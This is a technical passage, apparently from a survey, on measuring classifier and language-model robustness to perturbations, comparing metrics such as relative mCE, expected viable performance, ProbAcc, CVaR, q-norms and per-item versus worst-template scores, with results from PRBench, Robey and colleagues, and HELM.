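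ResNet-50, a more accurate successor to AlexNet, has an mCE of 76.7% but a relative mCE of 105.0%. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that corruption robustness in itself barely changed between the two networks. But despite its name, the relative mCE compares absolute drops. The conclusion changes if each network's drop is divided by its own clean accuracy, as these percentages, calculated from their published figures, show:

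| | AlexNet | ResNet-50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean accuracy | 56.5 | 76.1 |
| Average accuracy under corruption | 21 | 39 |
| Points lost | 35 | 37 |
| Share of clean accuracy lost | 63 | 49 |

ResNet-50 loses slightly more accuracy points than AlexNet but a much smaller share of its correct answers. AlexNet had fewer points to lose because it got little more than half of the clean images right. The relative mCE therefore understates the progress from AlexNet to ResNet-50.

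The choice between absolute and relative drops also affects how language models compare. Under the most damaging word-level perturbation in *Brittlebench*, Llama 3.1 70B lost 7.1 points and Qwen3 32B lost 7.5, but Llama lost more relative to its clean accuracy (11% versus 9%).

Both kinds of drop favour models with low clean accuracy. A classifier that guesses among ten classes is right 10% of the time with or without noise, so its drop is zero. Drops are easier to interpret when the models have similar clean accuracy. DenseNet-121, for example, makes slightly more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images (25.6% against 23.9%), but has a lower mCE (73.4% against 76.7%) and a lower relative mCE (92.8% against 105.0%). Higher clean accuracy therefore can't explain its advantage under corruption.

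### How large a perturbation the model can withstand

All the measures so far require the evaluator to fix the size of the perturbations. The evaluator can instead increase the size until the model fails. For each input, let r be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the answer wrong, with r = 0 if the answer is wrong from the start. If r is 0, 1, 2 and 5 for four photographs, the average is 2, but one photograph contributes 5 of the total of 8.

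This average equals the area under a curve that plots the share of photographs that withstand every perturbation up to a given size. Here the curve is at 75% up to size 1, 50% up to size 2 and 25% up to size 5, so the area is 0.75 + 0.50 + 3 × 0.25 = 2. The two measures are equal only if the search for damaging perturbations is perfect. Random noise has no single size at which a model starts to fail, because one draw may fool the model and another of the same size may not. An evaluator who samples can still plot average accuracy against noise size and measure the area under that curve.

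The area includes perturbation sizes at which a model makes so many errors that nobody would use it. McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, therefore stop counting when accuracy falls below a minimum τ. If a(ε) is the accuracy at size ε and D is the size at which accuracy first drops below τ, their *expected viable performance* is

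EVP = ∫₀ᴰ a(ε) dε

An invented example shows the effect, with accuracies in per cent and straight lines between the points:

| Model | Size 0 | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 | Whole area | Area with τ = 75% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C | 95 | 80 | 40 | 10 | 1.73 | 0.97 |
| D | 80 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 1.95 | 0.39 |

D has the larger total area, but most of it comes from sizes at which its accuracy is below 75%.

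McCoppin and colleagues found such reversals when they attacked an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network and three adversarially trained ones. The ordinary network had the highest EVP when the minimum acceptable accuracy was above about 95%. Between 85% and 95%, the network trained against the smallest perturbations did best, and lower minimums favoured networks trained against larger perturbations.

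The area under the accuracy curve also gives equal weight to every perturbation size in its range. An evaluator who instead weights the accuracy at each size by how often that size occurs in deployment gets the model's expected accuracy there.

### PRBench

The largest comparison of training methods by probabilistic robustness is *PRBench*, by Zhang and colleagues. It covers 229 models, 7 image datasets, 10 network architectures and 13 training methods, which fall into four groups:

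- ordinary training
- adversarial training, in six versions that differ in how they search for damaging perturbations and how they combine clean and perturbed images in the loss
- training on random noise, either one noisy copy per image or, in a method called CVaR, 20 copies with the emphasis on those that cause the highest loss
- a hybrid, AT-PR, which runs several searches and trains on the damaging perturbation with the largest region of other damaging perturbations around it

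Zhang and colleagues scored each model on 100 noisy copies of every test image, usually at four noise budgets, and also attacked it with several search methods. They report the average share of correct answers and ProbAcc(ρ), the share of images for which the model is right on at least a fraction 1 − ρ of the copies. With ρ = 0.01, an image counts only if the model is wrong on at most one of its 100 copies.

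The table shows their results in per cent for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under uniform noise. The last three columns include only images the model classifies correctly without noise.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Correct, budget 0.03 | Correct, budget 0.12 | ProbAcc(0.01), budget 0.03 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 94.85 | 0.0 | 97.64 | 47.07 | 89.82 |
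| Uniform noise | 94.17 | 0.0 | 99.12 | 70.48 | 94.90 |
| CVaR | 89.91 | 0.0 | 98.67 | 68.27 | 92.56 |
| AT-PR (hybrid) | 86.35 | 44.01 | 99.68 | 95.46 | 98.24 |
| PGD | 83.83 | 46.34 | 99.63 | 94.85 | 98.01 |
| TRADES | 83.34 | 48.99 | 99.55 | 94.55 | 98.22 |
| MART | 82.26 | 46.94 | 99.56 | 93.93 | 98.04 |
| ALP | 73.98 | 48.41 | 99.27 | 93.24 | 97.85 |
| CLP | 81.47 | 49.05 | 99.53 | 94.54 | 97.88 |
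| KL-PGD | 87.55 | 44.77 | 99.63 | 94.72 | 98.14 |

By this measure, all six versions of adversarial training (PGD to KL-PGD) improve robustness to random noise more than training on noise does. The models trained on noise, however, classify no images correctly under AutoAttack. Adversarial training may help against random noise because it moves the decision boundary away from the image in the most vulnerable direction. Random draws almost never point in that direction, but moving the boundary may also leave more room for them.

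Zhang and colleagues describe the gain in probabilistic robustness from adversarial training as free, and they cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods to improve it. That description fits someone who already wants adversarial training, but compared with ordinary training, every version of adversarial training lowers clean accuracy on this network by at least seven points and takes at least seven times as long.

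They also varied the type of noise. At a budget of 0.12, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Training | Uniform noise | Gaussian noise | Laplace noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 47.07 | 30.60 | 29.79 |
| Uniform noise | 70.48 | 49.32 | 48.09 |
| Gaussian noise | 85.32 | 70.46 | 69.42 |
| Laplace noise | 84.40 | 66.42 | 65.16 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 94.85 | 91.54 | 91.29 |

Adversarial training performs best under all three types. Training on Gaussian noise protects against uniform noise better than training on uniform noise does. The Gaussian noise here damages the ordinary model more, which suggests that it is stronger, and this probably explains the difference.

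### Images that the model gets wrong from the start

The comparison between adversarial training and training on noise depends heavily on the decision to leave out images that the model misclassifies before any noise is added. For ProbAcc(0.01), there are at least three ways to treat these images:

| Images misclassified without noise | PGD training | Uniform-noise training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left out | 98.01 | 94.90 |
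| Counted as failures | 82.2 | 89.4 |
| Scored like all other images | At least 82.2 | At least 89.4 |

The middle row shows the published score multiplied by clean accuracy, which is 98.01 × 0.8383 for PGD and 94.90 × 0.9417 for uniform noise. This reverses the order and puts noise training about seven points ahead.

The products only approximate the values in the last row, because noise can turn a wrong answer into a right one. A model may misclassify a clean image but classify 99 of its 100 noisy copies correctly, and the published figures don't show how often this happens. The adversarially trained model misclassifies more clean images, so it could gain more from this effect, which makes the reversal likely but not certain.

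The original definition of ProbAcc scores all images alike. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, define it for an input x with correct label y as

ProbAcc(ρ) = 1[ P( h(x + δ) = y ) ≥ 1 − ρ ]

where h is the classifier, and then take the average over the test set. The formula requires the correct label, so a model that keeps giving the same wrong answer scores 0 on that image. In their own experiments, the PGD-trained model scored 82.3%, close to the product above, but the noise-trained one scored only 79.2%, so the reversal does not hold for every pair of models.

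Zhang and colleagues say they corrected a possible inconsistency in Robey and colleagues' code, which is that it includes misclassified images. They object to rewarding a model for being "robustly wrong", but the written definition does not do this. They also quote Zaitang Li, Pin-Yu Chen and Tsung-Yi Ho (2024), who state that the robustness of a wrongly classified sample should be 0. That supports counting these images as failures rather than leaving them out.

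*PRBench* seems to use different denominators for different metrics. Its adversarial accuracy covers all test images, so it is not directly comparable with the random-noise columns. It also reports the gap in probabilistic robustness between training and test images, which is 11.4 points for the PGD-trained model at a budget of 0.03. But that model scores 99.63% on test images, so the gap could be at most 0.37 points if it used the same denominator. The gap was presumably calculated over all images, so it would largely reflect the ordinary difference between training and test accuracy.

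The denominator matters less as the noise gets stronger. For average correctness, the two models compare as follows:

| Budget | PGD, misclassified images left out | Uniform noise, left out | PGD, counted as failures | Uniform noise, counted as failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.03 | 99.63 | 99.12 | 83.5 | 93.3 |
| 0.08 | 97.89 | 90.92 | 82.1 | 85.6 |
| 0.10 | 96.59 | 82.32 | 81.0 | 77.5 |
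| 0.12 | 94.85 | 70.48 | 79.5 | 66.4 |

At budgets of 0.10 and 0.12, adversarial training is ahead either way. But for ViT-L, a much larger pretrained network, noise training is still ahead at 0.12, by 89.1% to 85.6%, when misclassified images count as failures.

Both denominators have good uses. Leaving out images that the model misclassifies without noise isolates the effect of the noise. This helps a researcher who wants to know how a training method changes the decision boundary, or an operator who has checked the model's answers on a fixed set of road signs and wants to know whether bad weather will change them. Someone who will use the model on new images needs all the test images in the denominator, because an error does the same harm whether or not the noise caused it.

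Leaving images out also makes models harder to compare, because each model is then scored on a different set. Suppose a test has 80 easy images and 20 hard ones. Models E and F both get the easy images right with or without noise. E always gets the hard ones wrong, while F gets them right when they are clean and on half of their noisy copies. F is at least as good as E on every image, but E scores 100% on the images it classifies correctly when clean, and F scores only 90%. Over all the images, E scores 80% and F 90%. To study the effect of noise alone, the evaluator can limit the comparison to the images that both models classify correctly when clean. In the example, these are the 80 easy images, and both models score 100% on them.

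## What do the mean, a quantile and the worst case each say about a model?

Aggregation rules are easiest to compare when they all apply to the same quantity, here the loss L = ℓ(h(x + δ), y) of a classifier h on one perturbed copy of an input x with correct answer y. The evaluator draws δ from the perturbation rule. A lower loss is better. The loss can be 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, or it can be graded, like cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which grows without limit as the model's probability for the correct answer approaches zero. In the table, E is the average over draws of δ, P is the probability over draws of δ, and ρ is a share between 0 and 1.

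| Rule | Formula | Meaning of a value u |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | E[L] | Over many draws, the loss averages u |
| q-norm (q ≥ 1) | (E[L^q])^(1/q) | The average is u when high losses get extra weight |
| Log-sum-exp (t > 0) | (1/t) · log E[e^(tL)] | The same, with exponential weights |
| Quantile, or ρ-essential supremum | Smallest u with P(L > u) ≤ ρ | At most a share ρ of draws have a loss above u |
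| Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) | Minimum over α of α + E[max(L − α, 0)]/ρ | The worst share ρ of draws have an average loss of u |
| Essential supremum | Smallest u with P(L > u) = 0 | A draw has a loss above u with probability zero |
| Supremum | Least upper bound of L over all allowed δ | No allowed perturbation has a loss above u |

The α that minimizes the CVaR formula is the quantile at the same ρ. CVaR therefore equals that quantile plus the average amount by which the draws in the tail exceed it.

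Sources index CVaR differently. Here ρ is the share of draws in the tail, so a smaller ρ is stricter. *It begins with a boundary* (Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues, 2023) uses the same convention. Robey and colleagues use the remaining share as the index, so their CVaR₀.₉₅ is the average loss over the worst 5% of draws. They also equate the quantile with F⁻¹(ρ), where F is the cumulative distribution of the loss, although their own definition gives F⁻¹(1 − ρ). Using the first formula with ρ = 0.05 gives a loss that about 95% of draws exceed. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), a smaller index is also stricter, but the outcome is a reward, so the bad tail is the lower one.

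Papers also use the term "probabilistic robustness" differently. Wang and colleagues use it for a mean, and Robey and colleagues use it for the quantile criterion behind ProbAcc(ρ).

### How the rules are ordered

For the same losses and the same ρ,

quantile ≤ CVaR ≤ essential supremum ≤ supremum

The mean is also at most the CVaR, and the q-norm and log-sum-exp both lie between the mean and the essential supremum. Either the mean or the quantile can be larger. For example, if 1% of draws have a large loss and the rest have none, the 5% quantile is 0, but the mean can be arbitrarily large.

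The q-norm at q = 1 and CVaR at ρ = 1 both equal the mean, and log-sum-exp approaches it as t approaches 0. As q or t grows without limit, or ρ shrinks to 0, these rules approach the essential supremum. This limit can be lower than the supremum, because the essential supremum excludes failures that have probability zero.

Suppose the allowed perturbations of a road sign are all rotations up to 30 degrees, but the evaluator draws only whole degrees. If the classifier fails only between 12.4 and 12.6 degrees, the supremum of the 0–1 loss is 1 and the essential supremum is 0. Even if the evaluator draws angles from a continuous distribution over the whole range, the essential supremum does not reflect a failure at one exact angle. Ordinary networks seldom have such isolated failures, so the two values usually agree if the distribution covers the whole allowed set.

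*Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) overlooks this difference. It equates the presence of an adversarial perturbation with a probability of consistent classification below one, but that probability only reflects the essential supremum. The test is also too strict for Gaussian noise, which has no maximum size. The noise has some probability, however small, of moving an input into the region of any other class, so no input would pass. An evaluator who wants a meaningful worst case has to set a maximum size for the noise.

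For language models, the worst case is often the worst result over a list of attacks. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines adversarial robustness as 1 minus the highest risk over all admissible attacks. An attack's risk is its expected damage, so this worst case is the maximum of a set of averages.

### What a quantile ignores and CVaR adds

A quantile limits how many draws may be bad but not how bad they may be. In this invented example, the evaluator draws 100 perturbations of one input for each of three models:

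- Model G has a loss of 0.1 on 95 draws, 1 on four and 6 on one.
- Model H has a loss of 0.1 on 95 draws and 5 on the other five.
- Model J has a loss of 0.5 on every draw.

| Rule | G | H | J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 0.195 | 0.345 | 0.5 |
| Quantile, ρ = 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| CVaR, ρ = 0.05 | 2 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Log-sum-exp, t = 1 | 1.65 | 2.14 | 0.5 |
| q-norm, q = 10 | 3.79 | 3.71 | 0.5 |
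| Highest loss | 6 | 5 | 0.5 |

The quantile is 0.1 for both G and H, and it would not change if H's five bad losses rose to 5,000. CVaR separates the two models because it averages those five losses. But it combines the number of very bad draws with their size, so it ranks G above H even though G's worst loss is higher than any of H's. J is the best model by CVaR and the worst by the mean.

The difference between a quantile and CVaR matters when a rare failure is serious. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used Grok-3 to write 25 non-adversarial rewrites of each of 309 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, then estimated how likely a model was to give a harmful answer to each version. The probability varied between rewrites, often in ways that a few sampled answers would not have revealed. If all 25 rewrites are equally likely, each has a weight of 4%. A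 quantile with ρ = 0.04 then leaves out the most dangerous rewrite, while CVaR with ρ = 0.04 equals that rewrite's harm probability.

### When answers are simply right or wrong

When the loss is either 0 or 1, every aggregate except the supremum depends only on v, the probability that the model fails on a draw. The mean is v and the q-norm is v^(1/q). The quantile is 1 if v exceeds ρ and 0 otherwise. Bungert and colleagues prove that CVaR is v/ρ, capped at 1. If a model fails on 2% of draws, its CVaR at ρ = 0.05 is 0.4, because two fifths of the worst 5% are failures.

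On a single input, none of these rules can rank the model that fails more often above the other. Over a whole test set, they can produce different rankings because they treat concentrated and scattered failures differently. Suppose model K fails on every perturbation of 2% of the images and never on the rest, while model M fails on 2% of the perturbations of every image. The table gives the average loss over all images, in per cent.

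| Rule applied to each image | K | M |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 2 | 2 |
| Quantile, ρ = 0.05 | 2 | 0 |
| Quantile, ρ = 0.01 | 2 | 100 |
| CVaR, ρ = 0.05 | 2 | 40 |
| q-norm, q = 10 | 2 | 68 |
| Worst case | 2 | 100 |

M is perfect at a tolerance of 5% and fails completely at 1%. CVaR changes more gradually because halving the tail share at most doubles the loss.

Plotting quantile accuracy, ProbAcc(ρ), against every tolerance from 0 to 1 gives a curve that contains most of these scores. The curve's average height is the mean accuracy over perturbations. Its average height between 0 and ρ is 1 minus the average CVaR, and its height at 0 is the share of images whose probability of failure is zero. ProbAcc at a single tolerance is only one point on this curve, and two models' curves can cross, so which model scores higher can depend on the tolerance.

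### Norms between the average and the worst case

Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021) proposed the q-norm in *Robustness between the worst and average case*. They argue that the worst case can overweight regions of perturbations with practically no volume, while the average can overlook regions that are small but not negligible. Values of q between 1 and infinity are meant to give measures between the average and the worst case.

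For large q, a few high losses dominate the norm, and plain random draws seldom include them. Rice and colleagues therefore draw perturbations with a Markov chain, a sequence of random steps that favours high losses more strongly as it proceeds. They then take the geometric mean of the losses along the chain. When the loss has a gradient, the steps use it, so the method is partly a search for high losses.

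The table shows their estimates of the loss for three CIFAR-10 networks, with pixel noise of up to 0.03.

| Training | q = 1 (mean) | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | PGD search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| On random noise | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

The adversarially trained network has the highest mean loss, the second highest loss at q = 10 and by far the lowest at q = 100. Its loss hardly changes between these columns, so it does nearly as badly on a typical perturbation as on a rather unlucky one. The other two networks do well on typical perturbations but badly on rare ones.

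Even at q = 1,000, the ordinary network's norm is only 28% of the loss the search finds. Rice and colleagues also tried flips, small rotations, rescaling and cropping, which need only a few numbers to describe. For these perturbations, the norm at q = 1,000 reached 87% of the highest loss, partly because that loss came from the same kind of sampling rather than a separate search.

Robey and colleagues object that q and t have no clear relation to robustness, which makes them hard to choose. For example, suppose one perturbation in a million has a loss ten times as high as all the others. At q = 6, this raises the norm by about 12%, and at q = 60 it multiplies it by nearly eight. If the rare loss were a hundred times as high, q = 3 would raise the norm by 26%. The value of q therefore does not determine how rare a failure must be before the evaluator can ignore it. For log-sum-exp, t also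 depends on the units of the loss, so doubling all losses requires halving t to keep the same weighting. A tolerance of 1%, by contrast, means the same thing for every loss.

### How the tolerance level can decide the winner

In 2022, Robey and colleagues proposed training models to meet a quantile criterion. The quantile is hard to optimise directly, so they minimise CVaR, its tightest convex upper bound. For each training image, their program draws 20 noisy copies and takes several small steps to find the threshold α. It then updates the network to reduce the losses that exceed α.

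They compared this method with others on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 network and uniform noise of up to 8/255 per pixel value. The table shows the mean and quantile accuracies under random noise and, in the last column, the accuracy under a PGD search, all in per cent. DALE is an earlier adversarial training method by some of the same researchers.

| Training | Clean | Mean | ProbAcc(0.1) | ProbAcc(0.05) | ProbAcc(0.01) | Search |
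| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 94.38 | 91.31 | 86.35 | 84.20 | 79.17 | 1.25 |
| On random noise | 94.21 | 91.15 | 86.35 | 84.15 | 79.19 | 1.08 |
| Log-sum-exp | 93.19 | 89.95 | 84.42 | 82.11 | 76.46 | 8.93 |
| q-norm | 85.07 | 84.41 | 79.50 | 77.96 | 74.76 | 3.24 |
| PGD | 84.38 | 84.15 | 83.18 | 82.90 | 82.32 | 47.07 |
| DALE | 84.83 | 84.69 | 83.77 | 83.53 | 82.90 | 50.02 |
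| CVaR | 93.82 | 93.77 | 91.45 | 90.63 | 88.55 | 0.71 |

CVaR training scores highest on the mean and at all three tolerances, but a search finds perturbations that fool the model on more than 99% of images. DALE scores about nine points lower on the mean and about six points lower at a tolerance of 1%, but it still gets half of the images right under search. A user who expects only random noise of this kind would choose CVaR training, and one who expects an attacker would choose DALE.

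The comparison between ordinary and PGD training depends on the tolerance alone. Ordinary training is ahead at 10% and 5%, and PGD training is ahead at 1%. Subtracting neighbouring columns shows why:

| Share of noisy copies that the model gets wrong | Ordinary: % of images | PGD: % of images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At most 1% | 79.17 | 82.32 |
| More than 1%, up to 5% | 5.03 | 0.58 |
| More than 5%, up to 10% | 2.15 | 0.28 |
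| More than 10% | 13.65 | 16.82 |

On most images, the PGD-trained model is either almost always right or often wrong. The ordinary model fails occasionally on many more images. Most of those images pass at a 5% tolerance but none pass at 1%, so the ranking of the two models reverses somewhere between those tolerances.

The crossing point depends on the dataset. On SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, ordinary training is ahead at all three tolerances, with 89.42% against 83.82% at the 1% tolerance. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, PGD training is ahead at all three.

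Later results for CVaR training were much weaker. Bungert and colleagues reran it on CIFAR-10 with the original code and four settings of the tail share, averaging three runs for each:

| Tail share in training | Clean | Mean | ProbAcc(0.01) | Search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 81.73 | 79.16 | 69.96 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 88.28 | 85.61 | 78.28 | 0.19 |
| 0.3 | 89.97 | 88.62 | 80.87 | 7.20 |
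| 0.5 | 90.74 | 88.94 | 81.57 | 1.99 |

The best score at a 1% tolerance, 81.57%, is seven points below the original 88.55% and slightly below the original figure for PGD training. The settings may explain part of the gap. Robey and colleagues selected the tail share from values between 0.01 and 4, but a share of the draws cannot exceed 1. In *PRBench*, CVaR training also scored lower than it did originally, at about 83% if images misclassified without noise count as failures, and plain noise training did better. CVaR training's original lead is therefore weak evidence that the method itself is better.

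In the rerun, training with the smallest tail share gave the lowest quantile accuracy, even at the tolerance it was meant for. Robey and colleagues saw the same tendency and suggested that training is unstable when the tail share is small. With 20 draws per image, the worst 1% amounts to a fifth of a draw, so the CVaR estimate is the highest of the 20 losses. Robey and colleagues also reported that a smaller tail share improves accuracy under search. In the rerun, this held on MNIST, where accuracy under search rose from 1.68% to 10.76%, but not on CIFAR-10.

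### Why a fixed tolerance costs little in high dimensions

Robey and colleagues also proved that a classifier can be robust to most perturbations with almost no loss of accuracy when inputs have many dimensions. They considered two classes of inputs, where each input is a list of d numbers. The classes are normally distributed around μ and −μ, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Perturbations are drawn uniformly from a Euclidean ball of radius ε, and the classifier is linear, so its boundary is flat.

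If the tolerance is zero, an input passes only if it lies on the correct side of the boundary and at least ε away from it. With a positive tolerance ρ, up to a share ρ of the ball may extend past the boundary. The required distance is then only

v_ρ ≈ (ε/√d) · Φ⁻¹(1 − ρ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The √d appears because a random perturbation is nearly at right angles to the shortest path to the boundary. If the classes are equally common, the best linear classifier chooses the nearer centre, and the share of inputs that fail is Φ(v_ρ − ‖μ‖). For ‖μ‖ = 2, ε = 1 and d = 3,072, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, the formula gives:

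| Requirement | Distance from the boundary | Share of inputs that fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct without perturbation | 0 | 2.3% |
| ρ = 10% | 0.023 | 2.4% |
| ρ = 1% | 0.042 | 2.5% |
| ρ = one in a million | 0.086 | 2.8% |
| ρ = 0 | 1 | 15.9% |

As d grows, the extra error at any fixed positive tolerance shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, but at zero tolerance it does not shrink. Robey and colleagues interpret this to mean that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness disappears, but the same formula shows that the robustness requirement disappears too. For a 224 × 224 colour photograph, a tolerance of 1% under uniform noise requires a distance of only 0.6% of the budget, so an input can pass even if an attacker needs less than a hundredth of the budget to change the answer. This helps explain how one model can score 88.55% at a 1% tolerance and 0.71% under search.

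Tightening the tolerance does little to make a quantile stricter. Cutting it from 10% to one in a million, a factor of 100,000, increases the required distance from the boundary less than fourfold. An evaluator who wants a much stricter test has to change the perturbation rule. If the perturbations vary in only one direction, as when only the brightness of an image changes, there is no factor of √d and a 1% tolerance is nearly as strict as the worst case. The theorem also assumes flat boundaries, so it may not apply to a network whose boundary curves sharply around its inputs.

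Their second theoretical result concerns the amount of training data needed. They construct a family of classifiers that differ only in tiny regions whose total probability around any input is at most ρ₀. A learner that aims for zero tolerance has to find out which of these regions matter. A learner that tolerates a share ρ₀ of failures can ignore them all and needs no more data than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. Zero tolerance requires roughly log₂(1/ρ₀) times as much data, or about ten times as much if ρ₀ is one in a thousand. The proof shows that such families exist, but it doesn't establish that neural networks behave like them.

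### A tolerance of one half is not the mean

The quantile at ρ = 1/2 is the median loss. Robey and colleagues remark that it equals the mean loss if the perturbation distribution is symmetric, but symmetric perturbations can still produce an asymmetric distribution of losses. Suppose the perturbation δ is uniform between −1 and 1 and the loss is δ². The mean loss is 1/3, but half of the draws lie between −1/2 and 1/2, so the median is 1/4. The difference can be larger when the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. A model that fails on 30% of perturbations then has a mean loss of 0.3 and a median loss of 0.

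The remark holds if the loss is linear in δ. For a linear classifier whose predictions are scored as right or wrong, a tolerance of one half gives clean accuracy instead, because more than half of a symmetric cloud of perturbed inputs lies on the wrong side of a flat boundary exactly when its centre, the clean input, does. CVaR, which Robey and colleagues use for training, does become the mean when the tail includes all draws.

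### Inputs that are wrong but count as robust

By studying the shape of decision boundaries, Bungert and colleagues found that the quantile criterion can count a photograph as a success even when the model misclassifies it, because the unperturbed image has no weight in the criterion. A classifier can therefore have a perfect score even if thin spikes in its decision boundary reach every photograph and cause it to be misclassified.

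The problem also occurs in real networks. Bungert and colleagues examined the CIFAR-10 images that a CVaR-trained network misclassified. For the great majority, the network also misclassified all 100 noisy copies, but for some it classified most of the copies correctly. Results from Robey and colleagues suggest the same effect. On SVHN, a network trained against a one-step search classified 80.69% of clean images correctly but 85.55% of noisy copies. If both figures are accurate, then for at least 4.8% of the images, the network misclassified the clean version but classified some noisy copies correctly.

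Bungert and colleagues propose to take the larger of two losses for each input:

max{ ℓ(h(x), y), quantile of ℓ(h(x + δ), y) }

An input then passes only if the model classifies it correctly without noise and also classifies at least a share 1 − ρ of its noisy copies correctly. At ρ = 1, the original criterion accepts every input and so gives every classifier a perfect score, while the revised criterion gives clean accuracy. The revised criterion therefore, unlike the original, spans the range from clean accuracy to strict robustness.

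As the tail share in CVaR shrinks to zero, the lowest achievable loss approaches that of adversarial training under mild conditions, but the best classifiers under either version can still differ from those of adversarial training. Bungert and colleagues give an example in which two data points of the same class lie close together and the classifier is wrong only at the exact position of one of them. An attacker can move the other point onto that position. Uniform noise lands there with probability zero, so even the revised criterion does not penalise this vulnerability.

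The hard threshold also causes a mathematical difficulty. Suppose two data points of different classes have overlapping noise balls, and the tolerance is slightly smaller than the share of each ball in the overlap. A classifier can divide the overlap into stripes, give half of them to each class and keep both points within the tolerance. Finer stripes work just as well, but a sequence of classifiers with ever finer stripes does not converge to a definite boundary. Partly for this reason, when *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (Morris and Murray, 2024) reviewed the question, nobody had proved that an optimal yes-or-no classifier always exists for either version of the quantile problem. Bungert and colleagues did prove this for CVaR, which has no such threshold when answers are scored as right or wrong.

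In Bungert and colleagues' experiments, the revision made little difference. With a tail share of 0.5, the revised training scored 81.21% at a 1% tolerance and the original scored 81.57%, and the revised networks still misclassified some images while classifying most of their noisy copies correctly. Bungert and colleagues attribute this to the training program, which estimates CVaR from only 20 draws per image.

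## Does it matter whether perturbations or test items are combined first?

An evaluator who puts ten questions into ten prompt templates gets a grid of 100 scores, with a row for each question and a column for each template. The order of averaging makes no difference to the mean, but a "worst case" can be either of two numbers:

- *Worst-template accuracy*: average each column over the questions, then take the lowest average.
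- *Per-item worst case*: take the lowest score in each row, then average over the questions. If answers are simply right or wrong, this is the share of questions that the model gets right under every template.

In an invented example, models P and Q each answer ten questions under ten templates and get 90 of the 100 answers right. P gets question 1 wrong only under template 1, question 2 wrong only under template 2, and so on. Q gets question 1 wrong under all ten templates and every other question right.

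| Score, in per cent | P | Q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean over the grid | 90 | 90 |
| Worst-template accuracy | 90 | 90 |
| Questions right under every template (per-item worst case) | 0 | 90 |
| Questions right under at least nine templates | 100 | 90 |
| Questions right under at least one template | 100 | 90 |

Both models score 90% under every template, but Q misses the same one of the ten questions each time, while P misses each question under one template in ten. If the evaluator counts a question as correct despite one failure in ten, P scores 100% and Q scores 90%. If no failures are allowed, P scores 0% and Q still scores 90%.

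### Why the per-item figure is never higher

Let sᵢⱼ be the score on question i under template j, with n questions. The two figures are

T = minⱼ (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢⱼ  (worst-template accuracy)

I = (1/n) Σᵢ minⱼ sᵢⱼ  (per-item worst case)

On each question, the lowest score in the row is at most the score under any given template. Averaging over the questions shows that I is at most that template's average. This is true of every template, including the worst one, so I ≤ T.

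To see when the two are equal, let w be the worst template. Then

T − I = (1/n) Σᵢ ( sᵢw − minⱼ sᵢⱼ )

No term in this sum is negative, so the difference is zero only if every term is zero. The figures are therefore equal exactly when the same template gives the lowest score, or ties for it, on every question. All ten templates do so in Q, and none does in P.

When answers are scored as right or wrong, the template averages also limit how low the per-item figure can go, because the share of questions answered incorrectly under at least one template cannot exceed the sum of the templates' error rates. With ten templates at 90% accuracy, that sum is 100%, so the per-item figure can be anywhere from 0% to 90%, and P and Q are the two extremes. With ten templates at 99%, the sum is 10%, so the figure must be between 90% and 99%.

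Likewise, averaging each question's CVaR never gives a lower loss than taking the CVaR of the template averages. Quantiles have no fixed order. For example, with a tolerance of 10%, P's per-item score is 100%, although no template average is above 90%.

### Which user each figure describes

A company whose software uses the same template for every question gets the accuracy of a single column of the grid. Worst-template accuracy is the lowest accuracy it could get. P and Q are equally good for this company.

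People who type their own questions word each one differently, so their questions come from different columns. If the wording is random, either model answers 90% of the questions correctly on average. Q always answers nine of the ten correctly, while P's number varies and it answers all ten correctly about 35% of the time. P's per-item worst case of 0% would occur only if every question arrived in the one wording that P cannot handle, which has a one in ten billion chance of happening. For these users, the per-item figure is a guaranteed minimum rather than a forecast, because it counts only the questions that the model answers correctly in every wording. It is closer to a forecast for an attacker, who can keep rewording each question until the model fails.

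*Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* averages over questions first and suggests the 5% quantile over templates for consumer products. That quantile describes performance for someone who uses the same template for every question, which few consumers do.

The per-item figure also matters when many people ask the same question. With P, a tenth of those who ask any given question get a wrong answer. A hospital that wants all patients with the same question to get the same advice might prefer Q, although Q is wrong every time on one question. But P's errors are easier to fix, because a majority vote over the ten templates would answer all ten questions correctly with P and only nine with Q.

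### Worst cases in HELM and RobustAlpacaEval

HELM, a broad set of language-model tests that Stanford researchers released in 2022, was an early benchmark to score each item by its worst case. Its robustness score uses several altered versions of each test item, with changes such as typos. It takes the model's lowest score on any version of each item, then averages these scores over all items. A model that answers all but one version of an item correctly gets no credit for that item.

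With paraphrases, the per-item worst case is often the only one available. The third paraphrase of a request for a recipe doesn't correspond to the third paraphrase of a request for a poem, so the columns of the grid have no meaning. The same is true of random pixel noise drawn separately for each photograph.

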